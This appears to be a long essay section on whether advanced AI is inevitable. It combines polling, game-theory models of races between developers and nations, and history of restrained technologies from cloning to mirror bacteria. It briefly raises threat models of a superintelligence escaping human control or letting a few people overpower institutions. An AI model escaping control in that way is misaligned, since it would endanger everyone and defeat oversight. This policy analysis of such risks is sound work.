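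People seem to react differently depending on whether they regard an outcome as certain or only likely. Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons reported in 2012 that people who read that a restriction, such as a lower speed limit, was definitely coming became more favourable to it, while those who read that it might still fail became more hostile. If people react to AI the same way, an executive who calls it "inevitable" will meet less resistance than one who calls it "very likely", even though he has given his listeners no further reason to want it.

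Laurin followed this up outside the laboratory in 2018. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days after it began than in the days before. She found similar shifts after a smoking ban in Ontario and after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. These findings could support either side of the argument about AI, since people may warm to powerful AI once it is in use, or to a ban once it is in force. A poll taken before a ban could therefore understate its eventual support.

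None of these studies concerned a technology that people feared might kill them, and opinions may shift less when the stakes are that high. Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, failed to reproduce a different finding by Kay, Laurin and two colleagues. That doesn't refute the work on rationalisation, but it is some reason for caution, and it would be good to see that work repeated on the same scale.

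### What people say they want

Polls don't show that calling AI inevitable has made the American public content with it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside a public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In total, about 64% said either that developers should never build superhuman AI or that they should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute has an obvious interest in the result, but Gallup, which does not, found similar views that year. About 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

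These answers are evidence about whether the people who would live with the risk have agreed to it. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone can stop AI, because a person can want a halt and think it hopeless. They also don't show how much people would give up for a halt, since anyone can tell a pollster they want safety without giving anything up.

AI researchers are more divided than the public. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers included a question about what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. A researcher could therefore answer "slower" and still improve her own company's models as fast as she could, because she can't assume at work that rivals would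 slow down too.

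## Game-theory models of competition to build AI

A researcher who wants every AI project to slow down can slow down only her own. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, where each player's best choice depends on what the others choose.

The central idea of game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If a race is an equilibrium, each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave it worse off, so the race looks unstoppable to the companies in it. But a game can have more than one equilibrium, and a law, a treaty or new evidence about the risk can turn it into a different game.

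### Winning by cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. A team with a capability of only 1.2 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.5, for a score of 0.7. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so this winner has a 50% chance of causing one.

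Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity" to it. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The mathematics is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose there are *n* teams with safety *s* and enmity *e*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

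Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that differences in skill can be up to twice as large as anything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
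|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Unsurprisingly, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close cuts safety to stay ahead. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell when cutting safety would help it win.

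However, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. It is also safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when skill and enmity both matter little.

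No team in this model can decide not to build AI, so the model assumes that somebody will build it and can't show that this is inevitable. The model is still relevant to the hope that joining a race could make it safer. Adding a team usually makes all of them less careful, even though the new team cares as much about safety as the others.

### Race or hold back

To ask whether anyone should build AI at all, we can use a simpler model in which two companies each choose to race or hold back. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that winning is worth 10, losing safely is worth 0, and each company loses 100 in a catastrophe. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if either company races.

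A company that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 10 − 110*p*. If both companies race, each has an expected payoff of 5 − 105*p*. A company that holds back while its rival races has an expected payoff of −100*p*.

| Risk *p* | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
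|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 8.9 | 3.95 | −1 | No confidence is enough |
| 5% | 3 | 4.5 | −0.25 | −5 | No confidence is enough |
| 7% | 3 | 2.3 | −2.35 | −7 | 87% |
| 10% | 3 | −1 | −5.5 | −10 | 53% |
| 20% | 3 | −12 | −16 | −20 | 21% |

If the risk is below about 1.9%, both companies prefer an open race to mutual restraint. Between 1.9% and about 6.4%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

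Above a risk of 6.4%, racing alone is worth less than 3, so a company that trusts its rival to hold back will want to do the same. But a company that expects its rival to race should still race. At a risk of 10%, for example, its average payoff against a racing rival is −5.5 if it races and −10 if it holds back. There are now two equilibria, one where both companies hold back and one where both race, and which one they end up in depends on trust. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, its average payoff at the same 10% risk is 3*t* − 10(1 − *t*) if it holds back and −*t* − 5.5(1 − *t*) if it races. Holding back is better if *t* is more than about 53%.

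The table assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, although racers probably hurry each other. Suppose one racer alone brings a 10% risk and two bring more. If two racers push the risk above about 14.3%, a company that joins the race expects to lose more than the 10 it would lose by staying out, so it should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

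### Which game are governments playing?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest between the United States and China is a trust dilemma, like the example at a risk of 10%, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that people who want the United States to race often describe. The case for racing assumes that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but conclude that racing alone would be a bad bet even for the winner, for three reasons. A rival that knew it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the system escaped human control, an AI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge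 of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

They conclude that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still work, but one of their examples suggests otherwise. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds, although it is 80% confident that China would hold back. It would need to be more than 90% confident to hold back too. Weak checks would be enough only if the dangers of war and domestic tyranny made racing much riskier than in this example. If they raised the total risk from racing to 40%, for instance, 60% confidence would be enough.

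*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is gloomier. It concludes that if the winner's advantage is large enough, players will race however terrible the catastrophe would be. The two-company example shows how that could happen. If the risk is 10% and the rival is certain to race, making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't help, because it is equally likely whether one company races or both do. But a worse catastrophe greatly reduces how much the companies need to trust each other. With a catastrophe of −1,000, a company should hold back if it sees even a 5% chance that its rival will. So in this example a huge catastrophe fails to deter only players who are almost sure that nobody else will stop, and telling them that AI is inevitable makes them more sure.

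A table of simultaneous choices also leaves out how rivals respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the case for racing partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose the risk is 5%, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but racing raises the chance that the rival races from 20% to 90%. Holding back is then worth 1.4 on average and racing about 0.2. This argument holds only if the rival can see what the company is doing and hasn't already decided whether to race.

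Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation easier. Four correspond to payoffs in the example: a large benefit if everyone cooperates, a large loss if nobody does, little to gain by cheating, and little to lose if somebody else cheats. The fifth is trust. A change in any of the five can change the game. For example, if a tax or a profit-sharing agreement cut the winner's prize from 10 to 5, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 1.9% instead of 6.4%. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do, which is much easier than negotiating a treaty.

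### Seeing whether the rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. These answers suggest a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each man would want to carry on even if everyone else stopped. But they are weak evidence, because an executive who meant to cheat would say the same thing.

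Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. In their model, two firms develop a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. Advancing the technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but using what already exists is safe. If another month of progress would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2%, the firm should accept up to a 2% risk of disaster that month to maximize its expected profits. Repeated every month for a year, a 2% risk becomes more than a one in five chance of disaster. When the risk is high compared with the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if the other will.

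If the firms can see each other stop immediately, they never go beyond that point. Whichever stops first knows that the other will notice and will then want to stop too. But if each firm takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival found out.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make the outcome worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the news before stopping itself.

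Companies can also slow down without stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a model in which firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping a safe pace are both equilibria. Above 1, keeping a safe pace is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

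AI companies often have more capable models in-house than they have released. In this game-theory model, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. Independent evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay.

Governments have a harder problem, because inspections can expose them to spying. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, since it would require enormous data centres that are easy to spot and different from most civilian AI facilities. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to train such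 a system at many scattered sites, or with much less computing power.

### When one country is ahead

The models so far mostly treat the rivals as equals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers a leader and a laggard who could deploy a risky technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use the technology unless it catches up. A leader well ahead of such a rival therefore has less reason to rush, but this doesn't apply to highly hostile rivals.

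The leader can also offer the laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact can be self-enforcing, because each side may gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

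*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a pause could work at first and later break down. In the main example, one country is six months ahead of the other when both pause. If the follower cheats straight away, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it learns less from the leader's work as the gap closes. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the follower catches up faster if it cheats later. It would need 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

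Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 in an open race and 0.6 if it holds back while the other cheats. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets 1. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. So inspectors can deter a government even if they would miss most violations, although a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

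As the time needed to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance. After 18.9 months, the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. The agreement can last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it can't start if they cost twice as much, or if they cost the original amount and the follower has as much computing power as the leader. These dates rest on made-up payoffs and costs, so they aren't forecasts. But in this model the agreement weakens because computing power keeps growing, which is a good reason for a treaty to limit new chips and data centres as well as training.

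A very high risk can undermine deterrence too. In one version of Gan's example, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let a cheater win than resume the race, so its threat to resume doesn't deter cheating. About six months of safety research during the pause lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable. The high-risk case resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each country would hold back if it were sure the other would race, which gives the other a reason to race.

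### What the payoffs leave out

In the two-company calculations above, both players agree about the risk, but real developers disagree about it. If one company puts *p* at 3%, it will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts *p* at 10% will also race if it knows this, so one optimistic company can start a race that the others don't want. But even the optimistic company expects only 1.85 from an open race, compared with 3 if both hold back. It should therefore accept a deal with reliable inspections and penalties, although it would break one that relied on trust. Only a company that put the risk below 1.9% would turn down both kinds of deal.

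Countries and companies are also made up of people with different interests. A payoff of 10 "to the United States" might go mostly to a few shareholders and officials, while everyone would suffer the catastrophe. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about other people's losses, restraint would be easier to sustain. A government can change its companies' payoffs by passing a law, but no authority can do the same to two great powers, and a new president may not keep the last one's promises.

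Technical assumptions can matter as much as payoffs. Gan finds that a two-year joint pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country finishes its AI, but 79% if the second country goes on to finish its own. Game theory cannot determine which assumption is more realistic.

A model can show that, given certain payoffs, no player gains by stopping alone. At a risk of 5%, the race in the two-company example is inevitable in that limited sense, because racing is the only equilibrium unless somebody changes the game. At 10%, it isn't inevitable even in that sense. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and says nobody can stop the race may mean that the companies don't trust one another. If so, she should ask what it would take for each company to see that the others had stopped.

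## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or built anyway

Models of an AI race use mostly invented payoffs, but past inventors and governments faced real ones, so their choices offer another test of the claim that people will build whatever they can. Taken literally, the claim is false. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people have never built most of the machines they could, because most would be useless. The claim is therefore worth testing only on technologies that somebody stood to gain a lot from.

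Grace thinks people often don't pursue even valuable technologies. She lists about ten fields that she guesses are valuable but that have slowed drastically because of worries about safety or ethics. These include human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. Other valuable technologies were delayed by a lack of effort. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody tried hard to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that economic pressure to build is weaker than people commonly think.

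Her research group, AI Impacts, later studied such cases more carefully in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others, which excludes technologies that were merely bad investments. By October 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed only three such cases that the group had investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It listed eleven more as plausible but uninvestigated.

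Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases, though he said that many needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some of Maas's explanations are doubtful. He says that early electric cars lost out because American buyers found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but heavy batteries with a short range would probably have been enough to explain it.

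These collections don't show how often restraint succeeds, because the people who compiled them were looking for successes. Maas points to a bias in the other direction, since people remember the weapons that appeared and forget the ones that nobody built. When a government gives up a technology because of the risk, later observers may also assume that it could never have worked. Individual cases are therefore more useful for learning what makes restraint last than for estimating how often it succeeds.

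### Cloned and edited babies

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many people expected a human clone to follow. Two fertility doctors announced plans to make one. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed that a cloned girl had been born, but never produced evidence. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

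No world authority enforced this restraint. Britain made human reproductive cloning a crime in 2001 and dozens of other countries have banned it, but the United States has no federal ban, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Cloning was also difficult. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, they had implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. A doctor who tried this with people would have risked his career and had to accept many miscarriages, and perhaps sick children, to give a couple something that donor eggs or sperm can already largely provide. Cloning is therefore good evidence that restraint can last without a treaty, but the temptation to clone people was fairly weak. Barnett and colleagues, who think automation is unstoppable, accept cloning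 as a counterexample for much the same reason.

Heritable genome editing is more tempting because parents might use it to prevent an inherited disease or, one day, to choose other traits. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him within days, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

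He had broken a strong norm, and neither his colleagues nor the authorities stopped him in time. But his example didn't start a race. Scientists elsewhere had the same tools, and many responded by calling for a moratorium. That restraint is now under pressure. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive said that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryos could be edited safely, and another company, Manhattan Genomics, set out with similar aims. In the United States, a rule that Congress has renewed in its annual budgets since 2015 stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of an edited embryo. Congress could let that rule lapse in any year, and a company could look for a more permissive country.

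### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the result might spread cancer, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better.

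Scientists seem to have complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and most agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and to defer a few others. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules in 1976. A university that broke them could lose its NIH funding, but private companies were free to ignore them. When the feared accidents didn't happen, the NIH began to relax the rules, and before the end of 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

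Asilomar shows that competing scientists can stop when they agree about the danger, even without a law. It is much weaker evidence that they can stop for long, because the general pause lasted about seven months, nobody had a product to sell, and everyone expected to start again. Competition soon tested the rules that followed. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified as safe. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one.

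### The bomb and its spread

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944. He hated the idea of an atomic bomb, but believed that Hitler's scientists might be making one and that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, so he resigned and left on Christmas Eve.

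Joseph Rotblat appears to have been the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled asking others why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb they had worked on for years would go off. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

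This is the kind of momentum that Thomas Hughes described. By 1945 the project had spent nearly $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, and when its first justification lapsed, the people in charge had another one ready. The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, whether or not it was a sufficient one, so momentum doesn't explain everything. Anyone who builds AI to beat a more dangerous rival could learn from Rotblat's colleagues and write down now what they would do if that rival stopped, then show it to someone who will hold them to it.

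The replacement claim holds for Rotblat, but it is much weaker for the American project as a whole. Rotblat's departure probably didn't delay the bomb at all. The Soviet Union, the next country to succeed, didn't test its first bomb until August 1949, even with help from spies at Los Alamos. Without the American project, the first bomb would probably have come several years later and in peacetime.

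After the Second World War, many people expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. According to Maas, governments undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

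Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so its failure does not show that it was foolish. He said this might happen "unless we are successful", and his government and its successors then worked hard to prevent it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for bombs of their own, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes.

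Restraint failed among the most powerful countries, however. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all built nuclear weapons, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 warheads. Several other countries could do without the bomb partly because an ally had it. This history gives much more reason to hope that a dangerous technology can be limited to a few countries than that it can be kept from all of them. If a single advanced AI could escape everyone's control, an agreement that let only two countries build one would leave most of the danger in place.

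### A ban that one side broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and helped to administer it, but secretly expanded its own programme. From about 1973 much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

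In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, because the treaty didn't provide for routine inspections. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it had existed, ending a deception that had lasted about twenty years.

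Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, distrust did much to undermine the ban, and both countries might have kept one that each could check. The ban may still have achieved something, since most countries never built such weapons and those that did had to hide them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* names the Soviet programme as its best example of a government doing in secret what most people condemn. An AI treaty that relied on promises would face the same problem. If training an advanced system still required an enormous data centre, inspectors would at least have fewer places to search than they would for weapons laboratories, which can look just like vaccine factories.

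### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to stop a technology, mirror bacteria, before it exists. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one of them. Proteins, for example, are nearly always built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules in the opposite form.

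Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and more than thirty co-authors warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024) that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Human, animal and plant immune systems might not fight them effectively, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might leave them alone. Kate Adamala had herself worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. She and her co-authors recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they wouldn't be so dangerous.

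The restraint has held so far. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be working on a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts told him that overcoming the technical difficulties would take another 10 to 30 years. Some of the people best able to reach the goal have given it up, so anyone who wants to replace them would start far behind.

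Governments have started to back the scientists. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible, and a UNESCO committee has asked for a worldwide moratorium. On 20 July the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The policy doesn't stop an institution that takes no federal money from creating them, though the institution might become ineligible for grants later. The government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous research of this kind would need further legislation.

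There is still no binding worldwide ban on mirror life, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published after a conference in Singapore in late September. Scientists also disagree about how early research should stop. Individual mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. One drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, so a ban on all mirror chemistry would deprive patients of a treatment. Ordinary synthetic biology is advancing too. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a cell assembled from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It isn't a mirror cell, but someone trying to build one could learn from it.

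*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, advises the United States to promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. People who say "we must build it before they do" about AI argue the opposite. The advice makes sense for mirror bacteria because creating a second kind would protect nobody from the first. Whether it makes sense for AI depends on whether the first country to build advanced AI could control it and use it for defence.

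The warning is less than two years old, and nobody was close to success when it was issued. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people may still try, because they reject the evidence, think they can contain the organism or want a weapon. Think Global Health similarly warned that self-restraint by scientists won't be enough, since it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined person once the technology was available. The hardest test of that restraint will come when a small laboratory can afford the work. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could make that possible considerably sooner.

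### Inventions that arrive in pairs

People who think nobody can stop a technology often cite simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telegraph and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the necessary parts and a need for it, whoever is alive at the time.

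The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and the rest involved more. Merton suggested that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions look like single discoveries only because scientists often drop a project when they find that somebody else has published first.

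In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model that fits these figures fairly well. In it, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The chance that nobody else reaches for a given person's apple is (1 − 1/1,000)^999, or about 37%. So about 63% of the pickers are replaceable, because somebody else would have taken the same apple. The model predicts that about 184 apples will have two people reaching for them and 61 will have three, close to Merton's 179 and 51. It also predicts that about 368 apples will stay on the tree, even though anyone could have picked them.

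Scientists crowd around the most attractive problems. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured this using records of research on protein structures. The structures that seemed likely to be most important drew more competitors, who finished faster and did poorer work. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that had less to gain from publishing first, which suggests that competition caused much of the haste. If AI research works the same way, a developer is most replaceable on the problems with the largest rewards, and her entry also does the most to make everyone else careless on those problems.

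This evidence supports the replacement claim fairly strongly for a single scientist or idea, but less so for large projects. Merton's discoverers mostly needed a desk or an ordinary laboratory, while very few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model. The second discoverer may also come much later. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other scientists ignored them until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. Genetics might have begun at about the same time without Mendel, but if a dangerous technology lost its early discoverer, a similar gap could give the world 34 more years to prepare.

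Neither the story of the telephone nor the lists show what happens when a whole field decides to stop. Scientists who make the same discoveries because they read the same journals can also read the same warning. When Berg's letter appeared in 1974, the scientists most likely to replace one another paused together.

### Choosing cases that resemble AI

Any estimate of the chance that people will refrain from building advanced AI depends heavily on which cases we compare it with, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons ended up without them, so restraint looks normal if AI resembles those programmes, but hopeless if it resembles the bomb in the hands of the great powers. Restraint also looks more likely if we compare AI with human cloning than with electricity or the computer, since no large economy has gone without either of those for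 long. AI has something in common with all of these, and there is no statistical rule for deciding which similarity matters most.

Critics of the encouraging comparisons argue that people gave up technologies that weren't worth much to them. AI Impacts estimates, for example, that geoengineering by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. But most of the benefit would go to the world at large, so no company could collect it. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about how much a technology was worth to those who could build it the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. An AI company, by contrast, can charge its customers, and a government may also expect a military advantage from AI.

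One reply is that some countries gave up weapons that had real military value, which makes it hard to argue that people only abandon what is worthless. Another, from Grace, is that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worthless to them too, and that they would build it only by mistake. This is right but incomplete, because such mistakes are easy to make. A founder who thinks the danger is small, or who cares more about being first than about what happens in thirty years, will still see enormous value in building it.

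Maas concedes that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned technologies took long, uncertain work with nothing to sell along the way, but AI companies can sell each improved model. In other cases, one institution controlled the whole project and could cancel it. AI also has so many peaceful uses that few people would accept a total ban, so a law would have to separate dangerous systems from useful ones, as biologists are trying to separate mirror bacteria from mirror drugs.

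AI Impacts adds that earlier forms of restraint could tolerate failures. A rule that prevents half of all coal mines or nuclear power stations achieves about half of its purpose. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment endangered three children, and scientists could respond by tightening the rules. If one advanced AI could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a ban as successful as the one on gene-edited babies would not be good enough. This seems the most serious objection to taking comfort from history, though it applies only if one system could do that much damage before anyone stopped it.

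The best reply is that AI depends on hardware whose supply governments could watch or cut at a few places. Inspectors can monitor nuclear programmes because enriching uranium takes large plants and special equipment. Leading AI models likewise need enormous data centres full of advanced chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Mirror bacteria are a much harder case. According to Kalra and colleagues, the materials are available all over the world and there would be few reliable early signs.

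Katzke and Futerman expect the facilities for a superintelligence to stand out, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a new AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has called for trusted and confidential ways to verify claims about leading AI systems. If training comes to need far fewer chips, preventing advanced AI will become more like preventing mirror bacteria. Anyone who wants to restrain AI by controlling hardware therefore has a reason to start while training still needs a lot of it.

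## What has happened in the AI industry since 2023

The AI industry's record since 2023 helps show how soon another developer would reach the same point if one stopped, and whether developers can stop at all. The record is short and comes largely from the companies themselves, but it is about AI itself, unlike the history of cloning or the atomic bomb.

### How soon a follower catches up

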